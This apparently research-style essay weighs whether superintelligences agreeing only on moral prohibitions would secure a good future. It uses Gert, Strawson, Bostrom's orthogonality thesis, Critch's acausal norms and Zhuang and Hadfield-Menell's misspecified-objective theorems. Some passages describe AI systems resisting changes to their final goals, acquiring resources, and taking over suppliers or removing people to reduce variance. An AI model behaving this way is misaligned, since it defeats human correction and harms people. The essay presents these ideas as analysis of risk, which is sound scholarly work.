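# Whether agreement on moral prohibitions, without agreement on positive ideals, would secure a good future

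## Prohibitions, ideals and moral convergence

Moral convergence is the hypothesis that intelligent agents who learned enough and reflected for long enough would arrive at the same moral views. It matters for superintelligence (artificial agents far more capable than any human) because such agents might one day decide how most of the future goes. The full hypothesis covers all of morality, while a more modest form covers only what morality forbids. In the modest form, superintelligent agents would agree, for example, that nobody may cause pointless suffering, but would still disagree about what is worth bringing into the world. This form is easier to believe and seems to rule out many horrors, but it leaves open whether the future would be good.

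*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) gives the example of a future with vast numbers of "happiness machines", beings in constant bliss who have no meaningful autonomy and never grow. Such a future could come about innocently. Over some centuries, people might freely choose to have fewer children, until the last of them die in comfort, of old age. They would leave behind automated factories that build the machines and keep them running for billions of years. Nobody would have killed, enslaved or deceived anyone, and nobody would suffer.

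Most people would find this a disappointing end to human history, even though nobody wronged anyone. The last humans got what they wanted, the machines have no complaint, and the people who might have lived instead never existed to make one. The disappointment must come from something other than a broken rule, probably a view about what makes a life go well. On an objective list theory, knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty are good for a person beyond the pleasure they bring, so this future has lost almost everything of value. Hedonists, who think that only the quality of conscious experience counts, could instead conclude that it would be wasteful to spend resources on rich, striving, human-like lives when the same resources could support more bliss.

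### Rules that exclude and ideals that rank

A *prohibition* is a moral rule that forbids some acts and leaves the agent free to choose among the rest. For example, a woman selling her old car may not lie about the brakes, but she may sell it to anyone she likes or decide to keep it.

A *positive ideal* is a conception of something worth creating or promoting, such as happiness, knowledge or love. A father acts on one when he teaches his daughter the piano because he thinks a life with music is better, even though she would come to no harm without the lessons.

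A *harm-preventing ideal* is an aim of preventing or relieving harm, which asks for nothing where there is no harm. A volunteer in the first-aid tent at a marathon has such an aim, and if no runner falls ill, she has not failed at anything. Her ideal is easy to group with the father's because both call for action and not just restraint. (The philosopher Bernard Gert drew a related line between moral rules and moral ideals.) But in a world without harm, she would have nothing left to do, while he would still have a reason to open the piano.

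Prohibitions and ideals also differ in form. A prohibition divides options into the forbidden and the allowed, while an ideal ranks them from better to worse. A prohibition can be written as a ranking, but it has only two levels, and all the allowed options tie. Adding another prohibition may rule out some of these, but the rest remain tied. Someone with a free Saturday who has ruled out burglary and fraud can still visit a friend, learn Greek or waste the day, and her prohibitions don't help her choose among these. In principle, a long enough list of prohibitions could rule out every option but one, but no familiar list comes close. An ideal of preventing harm does rank options by how much harm they contain, but all the options that contain none still tie.

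The examples here use an illustrative sample list of four prohibitions: no gratuitous suffering, no killing of persons, no enslavement and no deception. Nobody has shown that superintelligent agents would settle on these four, and adding theft or promise-breaking wouldn't change much. A *permitted future* is one that agents bring about and continue without breaking any prohibition they agree on. The happiness machines, given the history above, are a permitted future under the sample list.

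The list resembles what some philosophers regard as moral common ground among humans. Walzer, in *Interpretation and Social Criticism*, a Tanner Lecture from the 1980s, names murder, deception, betrayal and gross cruelty as things that virtually every human society has come to forbid. He thinks one person reasoning alone might well come up with these prohibitions, though in fact they emerged slowly, through many people's trial and error. This gives some reason to expect agreement on prohibitions. But the evidence comes from humans, who all feel physical pain and depend on their neighbours, and it may not carry over to artificial minds that do neither.

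Walzer also points out that the near-universal prohibitions settle little. They provide "only a framework", and nobody can deduce a whole moral culture from them, because societies fill in the details differently. Even the prohibitions need interpreting, since we have no definitions of murder or deception that are prior to all social understanding. Two agents could therefore endorse the same four words and disagree about cases. Suffering is gratuitous when it serves no purpose sufficient to justify it, and people dispute which purposes suffice, for instance whether respect for a person's autonomy can justify letting her suffering continue.

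### Final goals and the orthogonality thesis

What an agent does within the rules depends on its *final goal*, what it pursues for its own sake. If a person saves money to buy a house so that she can live near her grandchildren, living near them is her final goal. An artificial agent's final goal could be very strange. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, imagines agents whose sole final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, to calculate the decimals of pi for ever, or to maximise the number of paperclips.

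Bostrom uses these examples to explain his *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. On a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, nearly every point would represent a possible agent.

The words "more or less" leave room for exceptions, some of which Bostrom lists. A very simple mind may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The words "in principle" limit the thesis to what is logically possible, so it does not imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligence any goal they chose, or that all goals are equally likely to arise. Bostrom also uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends.

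The thesis withstands many objections largely because of that narrow meaning of intelligence. Derek Parfit described a man who cares about his future pains as most people do, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this man irrational. Bostrom can agree, because the man could still be a superb planner and so count as highly intelligent. Bostrom makes the same argument about morality. Even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully understood them would have to act on them, an agent might plan brilliantly while lacking whatever faculty full understanding requires.

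*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) dismisses the paperclip scenario as highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. This does not refute Bostrom, since his claim is about what is possible, and an unlikely scenario can still be possible. But the paper could well be right about which agents we should expect to meet.

### Agreement in belief and agreement that motivates

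A convergence thesis predicts which goals intelligent agents would tend to end up with, out of all the goals they could have. In one strong version, the first of Wei Dai's *Six plausible meta-ethical alternatives*, most intelligent beings share similar preferences because there are facts about what one should prefer, and civilisations capable of spreading between galaxies tend to discover them. Paperclip maximisers still arise occasionally. Dai is openly uncertain which of the six alternatives is true. Even this strong version is compatible with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that agents such as paperclip maximisers are possible. To contradict Bostrom, a convergence thesis would have to claim that high intelligence makes certain final goals unavoidable.

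*Against Coercion* (2026) describes a similar hope in terms of moral realism, the view that some things are objectively good or bad. If realism is true, AI systems could discover moral values and adopt them voluntarily, because both they and humans would be rational agents able to recognize the same moral facts.

However, agents can discover a value without adopting it. They could agree in belief, giving the same answers to every moral question, without letting those answers affect their plans. *Motivating convergence* is agreement that guides what agents do. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by Moorhouse and MacAskill, sets a standard of convergence that is widespread, accurate and motivational.

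Philosophers disagree about whether moral beliefs necessarily motivate the people who hold them. Internalists think someone who really believes that stealing is wrong must be at least somewhat averse to stealing. Externalists think a person could hold that belief and feel no aversion at all. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey in which about 41% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards internalism and about 45% accepted or leaned towards externalism.

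Dung argues that internalism, the view that sincere moral judgement necessarily motivates, does not show that a superintelligence would act morally. He is responding to an argument he takes from Olle Häggström, which says that there are moral truths and that a superintelligence would know them, so if internalism is true, it would be motivated to act morally. Dung grants the strongest form of internalism for the sake of argument. His counterexample is the amoralist, perhaps a professor of ethics who gives excellent moral advice but feels no motivation to follow it. Internalists can accept that such people exist and deny only that the professor's statements express genuine moral judgements. Similarly, a machine could write that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Internalism would imply only that the machine had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung calls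 "not comforting".

Forethought points out that, if moral beliefs do motivate, people attached to their present interests may prefer not to learn moral facts that would move them to act against those interests. It gives avoiding lectures about giving to charity as a possible everyday example.

Dung's reply seems right, but it only blocks the step from knowing about morality to behaving well. Intelligence and goals would also be connected if an agent could not acquire certain abilities without having certain goals, and Dung accepts that this would undermine the orthogonality thesis. The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that learning to respond properly to evidence and learning to respond properly to ethical considerations may depend on each other in roughly this way. Dung counters that in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, developers can aim much the same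 learning process at almost any reward. Some game-playing systems, for example, have learned to move in circles indefinitely because circling happened to collect points. He concedes that it is an open question whether the same freedom holds for the enormous range of skills a superintelligence would need.

Mere agreement in belief would not even prevent the killing. If we generously assume that motivating convergence happens and covers the sample list, some final goals become impossible to pursue. No agent can maximise suffering or collect slaves while keeping to the rules. Many other goals survive under restrictions. The sand-counter can keep counting. The paperclip maximiser may no longer kill people for their atoms, which makes it far less dangerous, but it can still turn an uninhabited asteroid into paperclips.

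Convergence of this sort narrows the orthogonality thesis, because all the agents that converge will refuse the same acts, whatever else they want. Refuting the thesis would require the remaining goals to be few and similar, but four prohibitions leave an immense and varied range of goals.

### Empty, barren and worthless futures

Agents with such a mixture of goals could produce futures that disappoint in different ways. An *empty future* has no conscious beings, as when the sand-counter works on alone after the last animal has died. A *barren future* has conscious beings but few or none of the goods that a given positive ideal names. Whether a future is barren therefore depends on the ideal, and the happiness machines' future is barren if the ideal is friendship or knowledge but abundant if it is pleasure.

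A future can be *worthless* in two senses that are easy to confuse. In the absolute sense, it is no better than extinction, which Moorhouse and MacAskill define as the human population falling to zero with no morally valuable successor. In the relative sense, it has only a tiny share of the value that was achievable. The standard for the relative sense is the *best feasible future*, one about as good as could be achieved if things went exceptionally well. Moorhouse and MacAskill place it at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. People disagree about how to measure a future against that standard.

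Moral views also differ on how many of the likely futures come close in value to the best feasible one. Few do on a *fussy* view, and many do on an *easygoing* one. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live at any one time, wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms no one, on an Earth restored to a natural paradise. An easygoing liberal would call that at least most of what anyone could hope for. Someone with a sufficiently fussy view could call it worthless relative to the much larger or much better futures that were within reach.

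That verdict is easy to misunderstand because, as Moorhouse warns in the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, talk of tiny fractions makes a future sound barren or hollow when it may be neither. Our own world with all the harm and pain removed might achieve only a minute part of what a great future could. Its joy, freedom and discovery would still be real, and it would be vastly better than extinction.

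## The view that rational agents would agree on what to forbid but not on what to pursue

Bernard Gert, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, argued that all rational people would accept the same basic moral rules, even if their plans for life differed. He based the argument on what people want to avoid.

### Gert's argument from five harms

Gert (2011), in *The Usefulness of a Comprehensive Systematic Moral Theory*, names five harms that all rational persons want to avoid unless they have a reason not to: death, pain, disability, loss of freedom and loss of pleasure. A patient who accepts the pain of surgery to save her leg has such a reason. Someone who burned her own hand for no reason would be irrational in Gert's sense. This claim concerns only harm to oneself, so it does not imply anything about how a rational person will treat others.

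Gert asks which rules a rational person would propose for everyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality*, he sets two conditions. She wants all other rational persons to agree with her, and she may use only beliefs that all of them share. This excludes religious and scientific beliefs, since rational people differ over both. Gert called the restriction "the blindfold of justice", according to a review of one of his books in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. She may still use the knowledge that people make mistakes and can be hurt. A devout surgeon and an atheist farmer can't settle their differences about God under these conditions, but each knows that the other could kill her, and each would like a rule against killing.

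Gert's *How common morality relates to business and the professions* lists the ten rules that rational agents end up with. Five forbid killing, causing pain, disabling, and depriving people of freedom or pleasure. The other five forbid deceiving and cheating, and require people to keep their promises, obey the law and do their duty. Breaking one of these five doesn't always hurt someone, but people suffer when others generally ignore them. All ten allow exceptions for good reasons, and together they cover nearly everything on the sample list.

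Gert thinks rational people would encourage helping others but not require it, even though they want to be helped themselves. A rule against causing harm takes away little of anyone's freedom, because most of what people want to do harms nobody, but a rule that required people to relieve harm whenever they could would take away all of it. A nurse home from a long shift could never rest, because somebody somewhere would still be in pain. Gert adds that a person can obey the rule against killing all the time and towards everyone, while nobody can relieve everyone's pain. It therefore makes sense to punish people for killing but not for leaving some suffering unrelieved.

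The reviewer objects that help sometimes seems to be required, when the helper would sacrifice little or nothing, and mentions W. D. Ross, who counted beneficence among our duties. This seems right, since Gert's worry that duty would take over a person's life doesn't apply to pulling a toddler out of a puddle. But a duty of easy rescue makes little difference to what a future would contain, because it applies only when someone needs rescuing.

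The same is true of everything Gert encourages. His moral ideals include preventing death, relieving pain and preventing the loss of freedom. He calls these "positive goals" because they give people something to do, but this report classes them as harm-preventing ideals. Even the rule against depriving people of pleasure only protects pleasures that existing people have or could get, and doesn't require anyone to create new people who would enjoy themselves. Suppose every superintelligence adopted all of Gert's rules and ideals and worked at them tirelessly. In a cosmos without conscious beings, there would be no deaths to postpone and no pain to relieve, so they would have nothing to do under those ideals. Gert need not see this as a defect, since he defines morality as a system for lessening harm and leaves people's other projects to them.

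Gert also does not claim that people who accept the rules would agree about every case, since they may rank the harms differently. His example is a speed limit that would take away millions of drivers' freedom to drive between 100 and 130 kilometres an hour so that fewer people die or get hurt. Equally informed and impartial people can disagree about whether that is worth it, and Gert thinks some such disagreements have no resolution.

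### Shared rules beneath conflicting ideals

Gert explains why people with different aims could share rules, but it is a separate question why their aims would stay different. Strawson (1961), in *Social Morality and Individual Ideal*, starts with those differences. He says people form conflicting pictures of an ideal life, such as a life of service, solitary contemplation, honour, power, exquisite luxury or closeness to nature. Even one person can be drawn to several of these ideals. A banker might spend Sunday reading a novel about a monk and envying him, then enjoy closing a deal on Monday.

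Strawson thinks that few people have a single harmonious ideal that gives each of these pictures its place. He recalls the failed friendship between Bertrand Russell and D. H. Lawrence. Russell decided that there was nothing in what Lawrence said, and Lawrence told him to go back to mathematics. Someone who knows both men's work may feel that each was right, and Strawson thinks it would be absurd to hope to reconcile their views. If so, more reflection might not help, since the reader who understands both sides best is the one who feels drawn to both. But this is evidence about the human imagination, and other minds might not feel drawn in this way at all.

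Almost any of these lives requires a society, and a society requires rules that most of its members keep. On what Strawson calls the minimal conception, morality consists of those rules and matters only because everything else that matters depends on it. He thinks this conception is a useful place to begin but too thin to be the whole of morality. Societies demand very different things, but he expects almost any moral system to include some obligation not to injure others, some duty of mutual aid, some form of honesty, and justice in the sense that people who make claims on others must accept claims in return. Because it includes mutual aid, this shared core is a little wider than a list of prohibitions, though much of the aid would consist of relieving harm.

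Strawson doesn't see disagreement about ideals as a problem. He says any loss of variety would impoverish human life, and he finds it "intolerable" to be told that everyone should live by the same ideal. This love of variety is itself a positive ideal, and his shared rules do little to protect it. If everyone freely settled into the same quiet suburban life, nobody would be injured or deceived, but the world would be poorer by Strawson's standard.

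Karl Popper made a similar contrast in politics. In *Utopia and Violence*, Popper (1948) argues that people can agree on the worst evils of their society much more easily than on an ideal society. People already suffer from hunger and disease and can describe them, while the ideal society exists only in people's dreams. He also thinks that no scientific method can determine the ultimate ends of politics. Differences over the ideal state therefore "cannot always be smoothed out by the method of argument" (quoted in *Popper's Critique of Utopianism and Defence of Negative Utilitarianism*, 2018), and people who can't persuade one another may turn to force. Popper wanted reformers to attack what *The Politics of Democracy*, a 1951 review, calls "the greatest and most visible evils" instead of pursuing a final good for society.

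Popper claims only that evils are easier to agree on than ideals. People might still agree on an ideal someday, especially if they had far more time and ability to argue than humans do. If evils are easier to agree on because somebody is there to complain about them, then ease of agreement depends on who is around to complain rather than on how much is at stake. This is awkward for his explanation because there may be nobody to miss a good that never comes into existence.

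### Why agreement on goods may run out

People seem to agree about many goods, such as health, wealth and autonomy. Forethought replies that these are useful for almost any aim. A hedonist and someone who thinks well-being is getting what one wants will both vote for a new hospital. The hedonist wants it because illness hurts, and the other because sick people can't do what they want to do, but neither values health for its own sake. The two can work together for a long time while resources and technology are limited. With enough technology, each could pursue exactly the kind of life she thinks best. The hedonist might choose undifferentiated bliss in which people hardly want anything, and the other might regard that as worse than what they had before.

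Forethought describes this as two lists of priorities that eventually fork. Both might begin with curing the diseases that are easy to cure and then ending extreme poverty, and they might match for many more items. After the fork, pursuing a near-best future on one view rules out a near-best future on the other. Even two hedonists could diverge this way if they disagreed about which experiences are best.

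How much it matters that agents disagree about what to pursue depends on how much value is still at stake once they agree on what to forbid. On an easygoing view that may be rather little, but on a fussy view even extensive agreement secures only a small part of the achievable value.

Forethought gives two more reasons to think that people would agree on less later than they do now. First, people have strong incentives to conform. The Mormon Church had long endorsed polygamy, but in 1890, under intense pressure from the US government, its president announced a revelation against the practice. Most Mormons now disapprove of it. Second, people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who start from the same place and each walk ten metres will still be close together, but after a hundred miles they could be very far apart.

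Forethought uses these arguments against the hope that people will converge on the whole truth about what is good, but they also count against expecting agreement on prohibitions. Honesty, like health, is useful for almost any aim. Someone who saw nothing wrong with killing would have strong reasons to keep quiet about that view. Long reflection could lead an agent away from its prohibitions as well as its ideals.

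Prohibitions do have the advantage that agents can often combine them. If one agent objects only to deception and another only to killing, a third can satisfy both by neither deceiving nor killing. Two ideals are harder to combine when each would use the whole of the same galaxy. But combining prohibitions only helps agents live with their disagreement about what to forbid, and doesn't resolve it. It also fails when one agent's prohibition rules out another's ideal, for example if one forbids creating any mind that cannot consent and the other wants to fill the galaxy with blissful new minds.

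### Whether the argument extends to superintelligences

Gert did not think his argument covered every intelligent being. He described common morality as a guide for vulnerable and fallible persons, not intended for "Gods or other omnipotent and omniscient beings". Beings that nobody could hurt would not need its protection, and beings that never made mistakes could do without its rules, because telling them what morality is for would be enough. He thought that Kant and many utilitarians, by contrast, wrote as though for gods.

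A rival could damage even a superintelligence, which could also mispredict what the rival would do, so Gert's argument might apply to several superintelligences of roughly equal power. But it would probably give them different rules from ours. A paperclip maximiser would want to avoid three of Gert's five harms (destruction, disablement and confinement) because each would mean fewer paperclips. If it could not feel pain or pleasure, it would have no reason of its own to want protection from the other two, pain and the loss of pleasure. A treaty among such machines could forbid them to destroy, disable or imprison one another without mentioning pain. People may be most confident that superintelligences would accept a prohibition on causing gratuitous suffering, yet Gert's argument gives such machines little reason to accept it.

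Greater reliability would also change what the agents agreed on. People need a firm rule against lying partly because they are bad at judging when a lie would do more good than harm, and worse at it when the lie would benefit them. Agents that almost never misjudged this might drop the rule and agree only on its purpose of preventing harm. They would then lie whenever a lie prevented more harm than it caused. They would be agreeing on a positive ideal, and their agreement would be a weaker guarantee against deception than the sample list implies.

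Rational agents could also endorse moral rules without keeping them. In Gert's theory, as the reviewer explains, acting morally is never irrational, but acting immorally is not always irrational either. A person is irrational if she ignores a serious harm to herself with nothing to gain, but not necessarily if she ignores a harm to someone else. Gert's rational agents would all put forward the same moral system, but this is not yet motivating convergence, because any of them could rationally break the rules when they would benefit. Human societies deal with this partly through punishment, which works only on agents that someone can punish.

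### Three routes to agreed prohibitions

Gert and Strawson both describe agreement based on *mutual protection*, in which agents accept limits because they want others to accept them too. This arrangement protects its members. Gert says everyone agrees that morality impartially protects moral agents, meaning those whose own actions are open to moral judgement. He thinks people will continue to disagree about whether it also protects animals and foetuses.

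Strawson shows how much the arrangement depends on the people in it. He imagines someone who recognises that she benefits from the moral system but decides to meet its demands only when it suits her. Her position is consistent, though she would have to be a skilful hypocrite. Strawson says that such thorough egotism is rare among humans, and that no system of moral demands could exist if it weren't. Nobody knows whether such egotism would also be rare among superintelligences.

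Those outside the arrangement can fare very badly. Forethought observes that people who suffered discrimination often won better treatment by protesting, striking and persuading others. Chickens can do none of this, and humans kill about 200 million of them a day. Humans living among superintelligences might, like chickens, have nothing to offer and no way to threaten.

Rational agents might also agree on prohibitions because they understand why pain is bad. Someone who has been badly burned knows something about this, and what she knows doesn't seem to depend on the pain being hers. If a superintelligence could understand this too, and cared about it, it would have a reason to avoid causing pain to anyone, including infants, chickens and defeated enemies, who would not have to bargain for protection. Even people who reject objective moral truths can expect some agreement here, because the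 view that unnecessary suffering is bad is already widespread.

The difficulty is that a machine might know everything about nerves and behaviour without ever having felt pain, and perhaps without grasping what is bad about it. The insight also covers only part of the sample list. It tells against torture, but it doesn't obviously tell against killing someone painlessly in her sleep, or against a lie that nobody ever discovers. (Whether a similar insight would show that pleasure is good is a separate dispute.)

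*Acausal Normalcy* (Critch, 2023) offers a route through *restraint among powerful agents*. Acausal trade is a proposed form of cooperation in which agents that cannot communicate each work out what the other would do and act accordingly. In the usual story, one civilisation cares about animals and another about beautiful paperclips. Each simulates the other, and the first makes some paperclips because it expects the second to give some animals happy lives. Critch thinks this story overemphasises simulations and deals between pairs. A civilisation could, with less effort, reason about what civilisations in general would agree to, and follow those norms.

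This may sound circular, since each civilisation follows a norm because it expects the others to follow it for the same reason. Critch answers with Payor's Lemma, a result in the logic of proofs. Let *x* be the statement that every civilisation keeps a certain norm, and let □*x* mean that there is a proof of *x*. Suppose there is a proof that the civilisations behave as follows:

□(□*x* → *x*) → *x*

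In words, the civilisations will all keep the norm if they can prove that a proof of general compliance would lead to general compliance. The lemma shows that civilisations that behave this way do keep it. Suppose there is a proof of *x*. Because *x* implies □*x* → *x*, anyone who has that proof can also prove □*x* → *x*. Given how the civilisations behave, *x* follows. This reasoning proves □*x* → *x*, which is the proof the civilisations require, so they all keep the norm.

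However, the lemma works for any *x*, including the statement that every civilisation makes paperclips. It helps to explain how distant agents could settle on a norm together, but it gives no reason to expect them to agree on prohibitions rather than shared goals.

Critch relies on the idea of a boundary, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence or a national border. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. By this norm, aliens should get our consent before they visit Earth. Critch suspects that such norms are widely agreeable because moral beings need boundaries to exist and function at all. This is plausible, but he offers it as a sketch. He also expects agreement on charity and mercy, which go beyond restraint.

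Wei Dai, in a comment on *Acausal Normalcy*, asks why civilisations would settle on norms when each could instead work out its ultimate values, express them as a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes), and merge it with everyone else's. Critch replies that merging is risky, since a partner might exaggerate its preferences to get more than its share, and that agents would need norms about boundaries to decide whether and how to merge. This is a reason to expect agreement on boundaries to come first, but it doesn't show that agents would stop there. If they did merge, they would share a goal as well as limits.

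A norm of restraint would protect beings that have a recognised boundary and can give or refuse consent. In principle, this includes a weak civilisation that could never defend itself, so the norm improves on mutual protection. It is less clear what consent would mean for a chicken. The norm may protect only those who keep it. A commenter on *Acausal Normalcy* at the Effective Altruism Forum suggests that agents who try to exploit the system would lose their place among the cooperators.

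In a later essay, *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026), Critch tries to work out which moral verdicts very different civilisations would share. He uses the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that people can coordinate without communicating by choosing the most obvious option. For example, two friends who have to meet in Paris but can't arrange a place or time will probably both go to the Eiffel Tower at noon. Critch imagines a huge variety of civilisations answering a question such as "is lying bad?", each trying to give the same answer as the rest. He says that the winning answer need not be true. It needn't motivate anyone either, since a person can dislike the Eiffel Tower and still correctly guess that the others will choose it.

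A commenter on *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* objects that the shared verdicts might not protect outsiders. Civilisations asked only whether stealing is bad might agree that it is. But if they were asked separately about stealing from their own group and stealing from outsiders, they might agree that the first is bad and the second is good. The answer about outsiders is what matters to humans who are worried about superintelligences. Critch himself strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey his norms.

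Some beings might get no protection from any of these routes. Forethought raises the possibility of digital minds that are designed to be unable to complain and that sincerely enjoy their servitude. Such minds would have no bargaining power, feel no pain, and gladly consent if asked. Many people would still say that their makers had enslaved them. To justify that judgment, an agent might have to appeal to a view about what kind of life is worth living, which is a positive ideal.

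## Why agreed prohibitions leave the final goal open

If superintelligent agents agreed on every prohibition on the sample list and never broke one, we would know a good deal about what they would refuse to do, but hardly anything about what they would do instead. The argument for this has four premises.

1. A set of prohibitions divides the futures an agent could bring about into permitted and forbidden ones, and does not rank the permitted ones.
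2. An agent that keeps to the prohibitions brings about whichever permitted future ranks highest by its own final goal.
3. Agents can share all their prohibitions and still have final goals that rank different permitted futures highest.
4. Some permitted futures are empty, barren or worthless, and some possible final goals rank these highest.

Agents who agree on every prohibition can therefore still choose different futures, and an agent can follow every rule while bringing about a future with no value.

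An agent chooses the permitted future that scores highest on its final goal. Agreement on prohibitions determines which futures are permitted but leaves that goal open. Two agents who accept the same prohibitions can therefore choose different futures, just as two vegetarians can rule out the same dishes on a menu and then order different meals.

The claim that agents can share prohibitions and want different things is much weaker than Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, since it requires only two possible goals. The assumption that an agent always picks the future it ranks highest is an idealisation. Real agents run out of time or settle for something good enough, but they still choose by their own goals. The claim about worth is the one people with different moral views dispute. Someone who thinks an empty future is no loss can accept the rest of the argument and be untroubled by its conclusion.

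### Five futures and two goals

Imagine an agent deciding what to do with a distant galaxy where nobody lives. Its five options yield different amounts of widgets and bliss. The units and numbers are invented.

| Future | Widgets | Bliss | Breaks the sample list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories run on suffering workers | 100 | 0 | Yes |
| Silent factories with nobody in them | 95 | 0 | No |
| A flourishing civilisation | 20 | 40 | No |
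| One blissful experience, repeated | 5 | 100 | No |
| An untouched cosmos | 0 | 0 | No |

An agent that has no moral rules and wants as many widgets as possible will choose the suffering workers. The sample list rules this out, because making widgets is not a good enough reason for anyone to suffer. So the agent chooses the silent factories, which make 5% fewer widgets. This is a great improvement for the workers, who are spared, but the agent is no closer to choosing the civilisation, which would make 75 fewer widgets than the factories.

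An agent that wants as much bliss as possible can follow the same list and still get its favourite future, because the list doesn't prohibit filling the galaxy with copies of a single pleasant moment. Both agents keep the same moral code in good faith. An agent that wanted nature left alone might choose the untouched cosmos, and one that cared about knowledge and friendship might found the civilisation.

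The widget-maximiser loses so little only because the silent factories are nearly as productive as the workers. If the silent factories produced only 15 widgets, the agent would choose the civilisation, which produces 20. People would then live well because they were useful. Similarly, an employer who may not enslave anyone may have to attract workers with decent wages. But the arrangement lasts only while good lives remain the best permitted way of making widgets, and better machines would end it.

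A longer list of prohibitions is unlikely to help unless the agents already share a positive ideal. To make the widget-maximiser choose the civilisation, the list would have to prohibit the silent factories, which harm and deceive nobody. That prohibition would not change the bliss-maximiser's choice. A rule against every future except the civilisation would work on both agents, but it would be a positive ideal in the form of a prohibition. They would have little reason to agree on it unless they already thought the civilisation was best.

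We also can't count on the agents to improve their own goals. Bostrom argues that an agent usually has a reason to keep the final goal it has. If the widget-maximiser started to value friendship instead, it would make fewer widgets, so its present goal gives it a reason to avoid the change. He allows for exceptions, such as an agent that already has the goal of becoming compassionate.

### What neither the rules nor the goal mention

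The widget-maximiser's silent factories contain no music or friendship because musicians and friends take up space and energy that could go into widgets, not because the maximiser is hostile to either. In the same way, a gardener paid only by the weight of his tomatoes may dig up the roses even if he likes them, and a rule against poisoning the neighbours would not prevent this.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that a system that controls many variables, but whose objective depends on only some of them, will often push the others to extreme values. The result may be very bad if we care about one of those. He compares this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* also includes his prediction that any sufficiently capable system will try to survive and acquire resources, because both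 help it with whatever task it has. This is one reason agents with very different goals could behave alike for a long time.

Russell's remark is less obvious for an agent with a modest goal. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, considers an AI that wants to make exactly 15 widgets. It could apparently do the job and stop. But accidents will sometimes raise or lower production. Let *v* be the number of widgets, and suppose that the AI's score is −(*v* − 15)², so that it loses more the further it is from the target. Its expected score is then

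−Var(*v*) − (E[*v*] − 15)²

The AI can make the second term zero by producing 15 widgets on average. The first term, the variance, still gives it a reason to make production more and more predictable. It might build spare capacity, take over its suppliers or remove people who could interfere. The sample list would forbid killing those people, but would allow the AI to cover an uninhabited planet with spare factories.

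*AGI is likely to be cautious* raises a different objection, that extreme values are likely only if the system knows its environment perfectly, which no real system does. Uncertainty gives an agent a reason to go slowly, since it might destroy something it later turns out to need. But this reason weakens as the agent learns, and an agent alone in a galaxy would have a very long time to learn. Uncertainty can also make an agent seek more control, as it does for the AI with the modest target.

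Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a precise version of Russell's point. In their model, a human cares about *L* attributes of the world but gives a robot a goal that includes only *J* of them, where *J* is smaller than *L*. She always prefers more of each attribute, but increasing any of them uses up limited resources that they all share. Each attribute has a minimum level. The robot scores higher with more of any attribute in its goal, and it keeps changing the world until its score is as high as possible.

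Their first theorem is that, if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the robot's goal will be at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could raise its score by lowering that attribute slightly and spending the freed resources on something in its goal, so the world would not yet have settled.

They illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers value the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Because resources are limited, the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Suppose, for simplicity, that no amount can fall below zero and that the site begins with 5 of each, so the designers' total is 20. A robot whose goal includes only revenue and engagement will raise both to about 7.1 and let diversity and well-being fall to zero. Its score rises from 10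 to about 14.1, while the designers' total falls from 20 to about 14.1.

The second theorem states that we can name any level of utility, however terrible, and the robot will end up at or below it if two conditions hold. The first is that moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This tends to hold when each attribute brings diminishing returns, so that ever more revenue can't make up for an ever more miserable community. The second is that at least one of the missing attributes has a low enough minimum value.

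We could add a moral prohibition to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model as a higher floor, though they don't discuss prohibitions. A rule against gratuitous suffering, for example, would limit how badly off the robot may make people, even when their misery would serve its goal. If agents agreed on enough such rules, the limitless losses of the second theorem could not occur. But the first theorem would still hold, so the robot would reduce everything missing from its goal to the floor the rules set. In an uninhabited galaxy, the floor for friendship or music is zero, because nobody there has a claim to either.

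The result depends on the assumption that the attributes compete for resources. In practice, some goods help produce others, as when contented engineers design better machines. A robot would have no reason to reduce such a good to the permitted minimum while the good remained useful.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also suggest ways to avoid the bad outcome. One is for the robot to keep every attribute missing from its goal at its present level, so that any improvement by its own goal would also be an improvement for the human. They admit that this is hard to arrange, since the list of things to preserve is probably long and partly unknown. It would protect a living world quite well. But an uninhabited galaxy has no friendship in it now, so a robot could build factories there, never add any friendship, and still meet the requirement.

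Another solution is for the human to keep revising the robot's goal, each time choosing the attributes she cares about most at the time. This brings steady improvement if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for her to react. It works because she already has views about what is good and can pass them on a little at a time. Agents who agreed only on prohibitions would share no such views.

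### When a prohibition becomes a goal

So far, the rules have limited how an agent may pursue its goal, but a rule can also become part of the goal. Bostrom suggests that an agent might make honouring its commitments a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they would be willing to make deals with it. It would then matter a great deal whether the agent wanted to keep its own promises or to minimise the number of broken promises in the world.

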